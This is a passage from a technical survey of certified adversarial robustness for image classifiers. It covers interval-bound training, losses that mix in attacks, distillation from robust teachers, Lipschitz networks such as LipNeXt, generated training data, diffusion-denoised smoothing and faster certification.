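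Mao and colleagues report that certified models have fewer active neurons. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues devised a measure of how tight a network's IBP bounds are and found that training on IBP tightens them, while training without IBP does not. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* describes the approximation errors as a strong regulariser that pushes the network towards simple solutions, which are easy to certify but have much lower clean accuracy.

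This is a difficulty of training rather than a strict limit on what such networks can represent. In 2020, Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as desired and has IBP bounds tight enough to certify. The proof does not show how to find such a network by gradient descent.

### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

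Tighter bounds, which verifiers already use, usually make training worse. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five kinds of bound on MNIST. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. They then trained the same architecture with each kind of bound and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3.

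| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The four tighter bounds account for how a neuron depends on earlier ones. DeepZ bounds each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two parallel lines, as Weng and colleagues do. For example, if z = x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, then ReLU(z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 1. Substituting these lines into the formula for y cancels z and gives an interval from 0 to 2, half as wide as the one from IBP. CROWN uses the same upper line but uses either 0 or z as the lower line. The hBox method uses plain intervals for ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative and exact formulas for the rest. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

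Jovanović and colleagues prove that when one bound is provably tighter than another, the best network for the tighter bound has at least as high a certified accuracy. A perfect optimiser would therefore remove the paradox in those cases. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, but training with it still produced a worse network, so gradient descent must be finding worse weights.

They identify two causes. The first is discontinuity. Suppose that in the formula for y, z lies between l and 2. If l = 0, both ReLUs are certainly active, so hBox cancels them and computes that y is exactly 1. If a small weight update changes l to −0.01, their state becomes uncertain. hBox then replaces each one with an interval from 0 to 2, and the lower bound on y drops from 1 to −1. The loss jumps from 0.31 to 1.31, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump.

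CROWN has a similar problem when it switches between its two lower lines. If z lies between −1 and u, CROWN uses the line 0 while u is at most 1. Once u passes 1, it switches to the line z, and the lower bound on ReLU(z) falls from 0 to −1. CROWN-IBP has the same jumps at its last step.

DeepZ's loss has no jumps, but it is too sensitive to the weights, which is the other cause. Its two lines have slope u/(u − l), which changes with the weights, and the method multiplies such slopes across many layers. A small step in the weights can therefore change the loss in a way that its gradient does not predict. IBP's loss is continuous and relatively insensitive to the weights.

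*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, reached a similar view by studying how smooth the loss is. Lee's slides report an experiment in which the loss started at 1.64 for IBP, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 0.85 for CAP, whose bound is equivalent to DeepZ. CROWN-IBP and CAP use tighter bounds, but their final test errors were 75.82% and 73.91%, compared with 73.19% for IBP. A method designed to combine tight bounds with a smooth loss had the lowest error, 70.92%. Jovanović and colleagues object that the accompanying theory assumes a continuous loss, which rules out hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP, but this objection doesn't apply to the experimental results.

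If the loss surface is the obstacle, smoothing it should help tighter bounds, and some evidence suggests it does. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over random changes to the weights. With this smoothing, training on DeepPoly (the same bound as CROWN) gave strictly better results than training on IBP, and the advantage of smoothing grew with network depth. Jovanović and colleagues had found altering the bounds less promising, because fixing one property often damaged another. In 2025, Mao and colleagues still judged plain intervals the most effective bounds for training.

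CROWN-IBP, an early compromise, starts training with a tighter bound and shifts to plain IBP as ε rises. The 75.4% in the table comes from using the tighter bound throughout. Applying CROWN at the output originally required a separate calculation for each class, which was impractical for datasets with many classes. A later version avoids these separate calculations by bounding the loss directly.

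### Bringing attacks back

IBP training makes networks provable with IBP's very loose bounds. Certification no longer requires this, because branch-and-bound verifiers can now certify networks that IBP alone cannot. They split a difficult problem into cases, usually by fixing whether a ReLU is active, and bound each case separately.

In the earlier network with margin c − |x|, where x lies between −1 and 0.5, bounding the two ReLUs separately could not prove robustness at c = 1.2. A verifier can prove it by splitting the inputs into x ≥ 0, where |x| is at most 0.5, and x < 0, where |x| is at most 1, so the margin is always at least 0.2. Training therefore only has to make the network simple enough for the verifier to finish. Three methods use attacks in different ways to weaken the IBP loss for this purpose.

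SABR computes interval bounds over a small box instead of the whole perturbation set. It runs PGD to find a damaging input, then places a box of radius λε around that input, with λ between 0 and 1, shifting the box if necessary so that it stays inside the perturbation set. A smaller box produces less slack in every layer. In the example with c = 1.2, PGD may stop at x = 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the small box runs from 0.2 to 0.5, where only one ReLU is active. The bound on |x| is 0.5, which is exact for that box but misses the worst case at x = −1.

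TAPS divides the network instead of the perturbation set. IBP passes intervals through the earlier layers and produces a box of possible hidden values. PGD then searches this box for values that raise the loss in the later layers. The box contains hidden values that no allowed input can produce, which raises the estimate of the worst-case loss, but PGD can miss the worst point, which lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each class because a certificate must cover every wrong class. The STAPS variant starts from SABR's small box.

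MTL-IBP simply mixes two losses:

(1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

L_adv is the loss at the attacked input and L_IBP is the interval loss. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure IBP. A loss that can vary continuously between the two is called expressive, and SABR's loss also does this as its box grows. CC-IBP is closely related to MTL-IBP, but it mixes the margins from the attack and the bounds before computing the loss.

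In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, pure IBP reached 67.49% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, about 11 and 8 points below the MTL-IBP network described earlier. At ε = 8/255, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was still about six points higher, but certified accuracy was almost the same, at 35.41% for MTL-IBP and 35.28% for IBP. Kaulen and colleagues tuned SABR and MTL-IBP across the whole range of trade-offs and found that SABR generally did better at high clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP gave stronger certified accuracy.

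### Why a verifier must run afterwards

A mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. In the example with c = 1.2, the attack finds a margin of 0.7, the true worst margin is 0.2 and the IBP bound is −0.3. The logistic losses are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85, respectively. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.45, below the true 0.60. With α = 0.5, it is 0.63, slightly above. The mixed loss equals the true loss at α ≈ 0.43, but finding this value requires the true worst-case loss, which is too hard to compute for a deep network.

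SABR's loss has the same weakness because it ignores everything outside its small box, and TAPS's loss has it because the attack on the later layers can fail. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust with any of these methods. After training, a complete verifier has to check each test image over the full perturbation set. It either proves robustness, finds an adversarial example or runs out of time, in which case the image counts as uncertified. The certificates are as valid as those for a network trained on a true upper bound, since the proof depends only on the final weights.

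IBP can certify a network in about two forward passes per image, whereas recent papers allow branch-and-bound up to 600 or 1,000 seconds. Certification is therefore much slower for the more accurate mixed methods, although the verifier does not need to run when the network classifies new images.

### Certified losses as a defence against attacks

Certified training usually gives lower empirical robust accuracy than adversarial training, and many researchers regard the two aims as conflicting. De Palma and colleagues tested whether certified losses could improve empirical robustness if tuned for that purpose. One reason to expect this was that networks trained with more PGD steps had lower IBP losses, even though their training did not use interval bounds. Multi-step training makes the loss closer to linear, which tends to tighten the bounds.

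The huge initial IBP loss of PreActResNet18 made MTL-IBP hard to tune. Suppose the attack loss is 1 and the IBP loss is 10¹⁰. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is about 10⁹ and the attack has almost no influence. Setting α near 10⁻¹⁰ balances the two at first, but once the IBP loss has fallen to 100, it contributes almost nothing. Exp-IBP avoids this by mixing the logarithms of the losses:

L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

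With the same starting values and α = 0.1, this loss is only 10. On PreActResNet18 at ε = 8/255, De Palma and colleagues were able to tune Exp-IBP so that interval bounds alone certified almost 20% of CIFAR-10 images, but MTL-IBP never reached a meaningful share.

They also propose ForwAbs, a penalty that needs less compute. It multiplies the input radius by the absolute weights of each layer in turn, ignoring the ReLUs, and adds the resulting output width to the attack loss. The penalty depends only on ε and the weights, and computing it takes a single forward pass.

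Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs to the training loss can prevent catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet18 trained with plain FGSM lost nearly all its PGD robustness about halfway through training at ε = 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding any of the three losses prevented this at both values of ε. With N-FGSM, they prevented catastrophic overfitting at 20/255 and 24/255, and the networks trained at 24/255 were more robust than those trained with 5-step PGD, which took longer. However, De Palma and colleagues tuned the methods at 24/255, and at 12/255 the same settings gave much lower robustness than N-FGSM alone.

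The benefit did not extend to harder data. On CIFAR-100, the losses prevented the collapse at 20/255 and above but lowered average robustness at every ε below 24/255. ELLE, a penalty that makes the loss more linear, did significantly better on CIFAR-100 at every ε. On SVHN, N-FGSM alone did not collapse, but adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255. De Palma and colleagues attribute this collapse to MTL-IBP's extreme sensitivity on deep networks.

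Training on interval bounds worked better with a shallower network and more epochs. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for CNN-7, a seven-layer network, after 160 epochs of training, with ε rising to its target over the first 80. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs used N-FGSM as their attack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
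| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |

Training with IBP and no attacks beat training with 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. De Palma and colleagues claim that IBP also won at 16/255, but the 95% confidence intervals over five runs overlap (21.72 ± 0.68 against 21.13 ± 0.60). At 8/255, IBP was more than ten points behind. Interval bounds certified almost all the images that the IBP networks classified correctly under attack (16.56% out of 16.73% at 24/255).

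The win at 24/255 matters more for theory than for practice. At that radius, an attacker can change every pixel by almost a tenth of its range in either direction, and the best networks score less than seven points above the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every CIFAR-10 image the same label. On CIFAR-100, both versions of PGD training beat every certified loss. Certified losses therefore help empirical robustness mainly when the perturbations are large, the network is shallow and the dataset has few classes.

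### Learning from an attack-trained teacher

Two papers from 2026 use adversarial training in a separate stage. They first train a teacher network with PGD, then use knowledge distillation to train a certified student network, which learns to reproduce some of the teacher's outputs or internal values. The teacher has better clean and empirical robust accuracy, while the IBP part of the student's loss keeps the student easy to verify.

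De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, matches features, the values that enter the network's last layer. The teacher is a CNN-7 trained with 10-step PGD, and the student has the same architecture. The method, CC-Dist, adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss. For each feature, it takes the student's value on the attacked image and the student's IBP bounds, and combines them with the same α as in CC-IBP:

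lower end = (1 − α) · attacked value + α · IBP lower bound

upper end = (1 − α) · attacked value + α · IBP upper bound

The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the clean image to the farther end of the interval. Suppose the teacher's value is 2.0, the student's value under attack is 1.6 and its IBP bounds are 0.5 and 4.0. With α = 0.1, the ends are 1.49 and 1.84, so the penalty is 0.51² = 0.26. The penalty is 0.16 with α = 0, which uses only the attacked value, and 4 with α = 1, which uses only the bounds.

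The following results are averages over six runs. A branch-and-bound verifier ran for up to 600 seconds on each image. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
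| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

At the two smaller limits, distillation improved all three measures, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. At 8/255 only the gain in clean accuracy was clear. Adding similar terms to SABR and MTL-IBP also significantly improved clean accuracy at the smaller limits but, unlike CC-Dist, did not do so at 8/255.

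The students were far easier to verify than their teachers. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, the verifier certified 1.2% for one teacher and 64.4% for its student. The student's clean accuracy was lower, 81.55% compared with 88.23%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was less than three points below the teacher's. At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy was 23 points below the teacher's. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results.

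Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL( teacher on clean image ‖ student on attacked image ) + α · L_IBP

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES also uses. PGD attacks the student, which is trained to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. For fixed attacked images, this term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. With ordinary labels, the attack loss keeps falling however high the correct class's score rises, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and another class 0.1, the loss is lowest when the student's scores for those classes differ by log 8, or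 about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. The distillation term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT also relies on a verifier after training.

The teacher's robustness transfers only if the student is trained on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and matched probabilities on clean images only, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. Matching on attacked images gave 73.62%.

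AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist, but the size of the lead depends on which CC-Dist results are used. Melis and colleagues first compare their main results with De Palma's published ones, then rerun both methods with the same teacher, training setup and verifier.

| Dataset and ε | AD-CERT, main result | CC-Dist, as published | AD-CERT, shared setup | CC-Dist, shared setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
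| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 64.60% | 65.20% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 35.52% | 35.60% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 27.88% | 27.68% | 23.57% |

AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by up to 5.4 points in the shared setup, but both methods were run with AD-CERT's settings, and CC-Dist did worse than in its own paper every time. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. Against the published figures, AD-CERT's lead is only 0.3 to 0.5 points, and its own result at 8/255 differs by 0.24 points between the two comparisons. CC-Dist also has higher published clean accuracy in all three cases, by 1.4 to 3.7 points. The evidence that distillation from robust teachers works is stronger than the evidence that either version is better than the other.

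AD-CERT also needs only a small weight, α, on the interval loss. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried eight values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Clean and empirical robust accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy rose at first, because the network became more accurate while the verifier could still certify its robustness, but then dropped sharply.

Distillation has not solved the problem at larger ε. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, every ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, including one trained on IBP alone, has a certified accuracy between 35% and 36%. SortNet, a network whose design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, reaches 40.39%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations in this setting and suggests distilling into Lipschitz networks instead.

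## Scaling certified models: Lipschitz networks, generated data and denoisers

Certificates become harder to obtain as networks grow. Interval bounds get looser with depth, so training has to tighten them more, and each extra ReLU whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases a complete verifier must check. Randomized smoothing works at any size, but it runs the network on every noisy copy of the input, so a network that takes ten times as long to run also takes ten times as long to certify.

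Lipschitz networks, such as SortNet, avoid these problems at test time. Their design limits how much the output can change when the input changes, so one forward pass gives a prediction and a certified radius. This limit also makes the training data harder to fit. The largest Lipschitz networks now have two billion parameters, but on ImageNet they certify far fewer images at an ℓ2 radius of 1 than smoothing with a pretrained denoiser does.

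### A radius from the margin

A network's logits are its raw class scores. Suppose the list of logits has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L, so that an alteration of length ‖δ‖ moves the list by at most L‖δ‖. The attacker wants to lower the correct class's logit and raise a rival's. The most damaging move splits the distance equally between the two, changing each by L‖δ‖/√2, which reduces the margin by √2 · L‖δ‖. A margin of m therefore certifies the radius

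R = m / (√2 · L)

With a margin of m = 0.5 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, the radius is 0.354, or about 90/255. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually test a radius of 36/255, which needs a margin of only 0.2.

For a deep network, these methods bound L by multiplying the layers' constants, but the product can be far above the true value. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together the layers return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1 and the certified radius would be four times too small.

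Orthogonal matrices remove this slack. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so each has a constant of 1, and so does any product of them. The ReLU activation function also has a constant of 1, but it discards differences between negative values, which can shrink the margin. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs and keeps both.

Training has to enlarge the margin while L stays fixed. Multiplying every logit by ten would not help, because it would also multiply L by ten. A simple margin loss adds √2 · Lε to every wrong class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. With two classes, L = 1, a margin of 0.5 and ε = 36/255, this reduces the margin to 0.3 and raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.55. The adjusted loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss and can be computed without an attack or noise.

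### Keeping the layers orthogonal

An ordinary gradient step does not keep an orthogonal matrix orthogonal, so most earlier methods train an unconstrained matrix A and convert it into an orthogonal one. The Cayley transform, for example, uses (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), where Aᵀ = −A, and LOT uses (AAᵀ)^(−1/2)A. These inverses and matrix roots add a lot of computation. Other methods estimate how much each block of layers can stretch its input and penalise the product of the estimates.

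Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep the matrix orthogonal throughout and multiply it at each step by a small rotation. The exact formula for the rotation is a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute. Large networks train with small steps, however, and for a small update Δ the first few terms are enough:

exp(Δ) ≈ I + Δ + Δ²/2

For a rotation of 0.03 radians in two dimensions, this approximation changes lengths by about one part in ten million. The method uses more terms for larger updates and needs at most five extra matrix multiplications per step. Small errors still accumulate, so the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

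An image network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. Transformers do this with attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to control, and convolutional networks use weighted sums of neighbouring values. Assuming that the image wraps around at its edges, Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution within a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Apart from a possible change of sign, such a convolution only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, with equal numbers moving in each of the four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix channels. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2% when the shifts were removed. It fell to 79.0% when every channel was shifted, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

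### LipNeXt on ImageNet

The next table gives ImageNet results from Hu and colleagues. They trained separate networks for the two radii, using a margin loss called EMMA and a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. Clean accuracy comes from the networks trained for a radius of 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
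| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | not given |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt makes it possible to train larger Lipschitz networks. Its two-billion-parameter network took 17.8 minutes per epoch on the equivalent of eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt can scale this far partly because it trains stably in 16-bit arithmetic. LiResNet sometimes overflowed at that precision, and BRONet needs complex numbers, which use more memory and computation.

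The gain in certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 is less impressive. LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet when neither uses generated images, but only half a point ahead of BRONet with generated images. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt has a larger lead of eight points over LiResNet. The network that certifies 22.4% of images at this radius has a clean accuracy of only 41.0%, so the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by 16 points.

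Hu and colleagues say the gains from size do not saturate. Their experiments on 400 ImageNet classes support this for width but not for depth. At 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with about 16 times as many parameters. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers gave 26.8%. On the full dataset, doubling the parameters from one to two billion added about one point at either radius.

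### Generated images in certified training

Generated images improved BRONet, and Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested how far such images could improve certified models in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*. They trained four kinds of Lipschitz network on the CIFAR-10 images that Wang and colleagues had generated for adversarial training, using between 50,000 and 10 million generated images, and also tried several network sizes and longer training. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, 70% of them generated. The table compares the best certified accuracy of each kind of network with and without generated images.

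| Network | Perturbation limit | Original images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% |
| SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.78% |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% |

The largest gain that Altstidl and colleagues report is 5.28 points, for a SortNet trained without dropout, a technique that limits overfitting by randomly switching off neurons during training. Removing dropout makes SortNet worse when there are no generated images, so the baseline for this gain is weak. The gain over the best SortNet trained on original images is about two points. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and they warn that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. The gains in the table are larger than that, but many differences between competing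 certified methods are not, including LipNeXt's half-point lead over BRONet with generated images.

The gains mostly stop at about a million generated images. The largest LOT network, for example, reached 68.93% certified accuracy with 1 million, 69.05% with 5 million and 69.03% with 10 million. In adversarial training, by contrast, an earlier group gained about 2.5 points by going from 1 million to 100 million. Altstidl and colleagues explain the plateau through the gap between training and test accuracy. Generated images helped more where they closed more of this gap, and a million images closed most of it. A Lipschitz constraint already limits how closely a network can fit individual images, so the network may need fewer images to generalise.

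Certified training also did not show the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found in adversarial training, as certified accuracy at the end of training was always within half a point of its best value. It was less sensitive to the mix of real and generated images too. Training only on generated images worked better than training only on real ones, whereas earlier studies of adversarial training found that accuracy fell markedly when more than 70% of the images were generated. Once generated images were available, longer training gave the most consistent benefit.

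MTL-IBP, which trains on interval bounds, did much worse with generated images. At ε = 8/255 and α = 0.5, after 260 epochs, its certified accuracy fell from 35.08% with no generated images to 32.04% with 100,000 and zero with 5 million. Altstidl and colleagues conclude that the method can't benefit from generated data, but an unsuitable training schedule could also explain the drop. Clean accuracy rose to about 95%, typical of ordinary training, so the interval loss seems to have stopped constraining the network. Doubling the number of epochs also roughly doubled the number of images at which certified accuracy collapsed. Some of the figures are provisional, because the complete verifier had not finished after 24 hours and would have needed up to two weeks for certain networks.

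Later results show larger gains for Lipschitz networks. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Hu and colleagues, generated images raised the certified accuracy at radius 36/255 of a 68-million-parameter BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3%. Seven types of Lipschitz layer, in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all reached between 76.4% and 78.3%. One of them, LOT, scored more than seven points above the result from Altstidl and colleagues, but the rest of the network and the training recipe had also changed. The choice of layer now seems to matter less than the rest of the recipe.

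Generated images also allow larger networks to improve certified accuracy at larger radii. Without them, a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters certified 43.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, while one with 64 million certified 45.9%. With them, the 256-million-parameter network certified 54.9% and one with 512 million certified 55.8%. The 512-million-parameter network also certified 81.7% at 36/255 and had a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger network's lower result without generated images to robust overfitting. Altstidl and colleagues found no robust overfitting, but they compared epochs within a training run, while the LipNeXt results compare networks of different sizes. Both groups agree that once there is enough data, further gains have to come from larger networks or better methods.

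### Denoised smoothing

Smoothing normally requires a base model trained on noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier:

f(x + δ) = classifier( denoiser(x + δ) )

The smoothing theorem applies to the combined denoiser and classifier as it does to any base model, and the classifier needs no retraining. The original version used a denoiser trained for the purpose and certified only 33% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, well below the percentage certified with Gaussian training.

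In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. These models learn to recover images from Gaussian noise, which is almost exactly what smoothing requires. The only adjustment is to match the two definitions of noise. A diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √α plus noise with variance 1 − α, where α depends on the step of the diffusion process. The right step is the one where

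σ² = (1 − α)/α

Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1. The formula then gives α = 0.5, and the method multiplies the noisy image by √0.5, or about 0.71, before denoising it.

Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model for one step, instead of the hundreds used to generate a picture, and take its best estimate of the clean image. This saves computation and makes the classifier more accurate. They suggest that the first step already has all the available information about the image, and that later steps add noise that can only destroy some of it.

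For ImageNet, they combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier that had a clean accuracy of 88.6% on its own. Neither model received robust training. The table gives certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius, using each method's best noise level at each radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
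| MACER | 57% | 43% | 31% | 25% | 14% |
| DRT, an ensemble of networks | 46.8% | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Custom denoiser | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The diffusion denoiser leads by 14 points at a radius of 0.5 and by about 10 at 1.0. Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 2, but in their own comparison DRT is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, and ten points ahead at 3.0. Part of the gap at 3.0 may come from their use of 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of the usual 100,000. With σ = 1.0 and α = 0.001, an image can be certified at a radius of 3.0 from 10,000 copies only if at most three of them receive a different label.

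The comparison also favours the denoiser because its models were trained on more data than the specially trained ones. Its CIFAR-10 classifier was pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 76.7% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 32.1% at 1.0. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised these figures to 79.3% and 35.5%. SmoothAdv, a robust training method, reached 74.9% and 39.6% with extra data, so it was still better at the larger radius.

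Several groups have tried to correct the denoiser's mistakes. When it misjudges the noise, the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on, and some denoised images no longer show the original object. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify such images and exclude them from fine-tuning. It reports the best results among denoised smoothing methods at every ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) argues that the fine-tuning by Carlini and colleagues does not deal with extreme misjudgements of the noise, and claims the best certified accuracy and ACR to date. The strongest successors bring back some training for robustness, although they still start from ordinary pretrained models.

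*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), another successor, returns to gradual denoising, with 20 steps on ImageNet, and reports an advantage over the one-step method at high noise levels (σ = 1.5 and 2.0). Gradual denoising therefore suits large radii, where the one-step method is weakest, but it needs many passes through the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) use the diffusion model itself as the classifier. It denoises an image under each possible class label and picks the label that works best. They prove that this classifier has a bounded Lipschitz constant, then adapt it to noisy images to obtain larger certified radii. On CIFAR-10, the adapted classifier certifies over 80% of images at a radius of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5, compared with 79.3% and 65.5% for the fine-tuned version of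 Carlini and colleagues' method. It uses no additional data, so its advantage cannot come from a larger training set.

### Making certification cheaper

Denoised smoothing reduces training but makes certification slower, because every noisy copy passes through two large models. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 GPU. At that speed, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, compared with 15 seconds for the much smaller network of Cohen and colleagues on an older GPU.

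Stopping sampling as soon as the votes are clear enough saves computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, Betting CS, on networks trained with noise. It reduced certification time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy as ordinary sampling. Betting CS still samples every image it certifies, so its guarantee does not depend on how typical the image is.

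RRISE saves more computation by predicting the vote. Park and colleagues first run the base model on many noisy copies of each training image and record the share of copies assigned to each class. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image alone. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base model, and they retrain only its final part.

A predicted share could be too high, so RRISE adds a calibration step. It samples votes for a separate set of images and measures how far the surrogate's prediction exceeds the lower bound from sampling. It then chooses an offset d large enough to cover nearly all of these errors. For a new image with a predicted top share of q, the radius is

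R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q − d)

For example, if σ = 0.5, q = 0.95 and d = 0.05, the radius is 0.64 instead of 0.82. The offset reduces large radii the most. With d = 0.05, even a perfect prediction of q = 1 gives a radius of only 0.82, while a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples gives 1.9.

Park and colleagues report that RRISE comes within 0.84 points of the certified accuracy of ordinary sampling and replaces up to 10,000 passes with one. Preparing the training data takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 images.

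RRISE's guarantee is weaker than the one from sampling. With sampling, the chance of a faulty certificate is at most α for every image, because the only randomness is in the noise. RRISE's guarantee is an average over images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. RRISE can therefore give a wrong radius every time for a particular kind of image, and repeating the calculation gives the same result. The guarantee also no longer holds if the distribution of images changes after calibration, for example because a camera is replaced.

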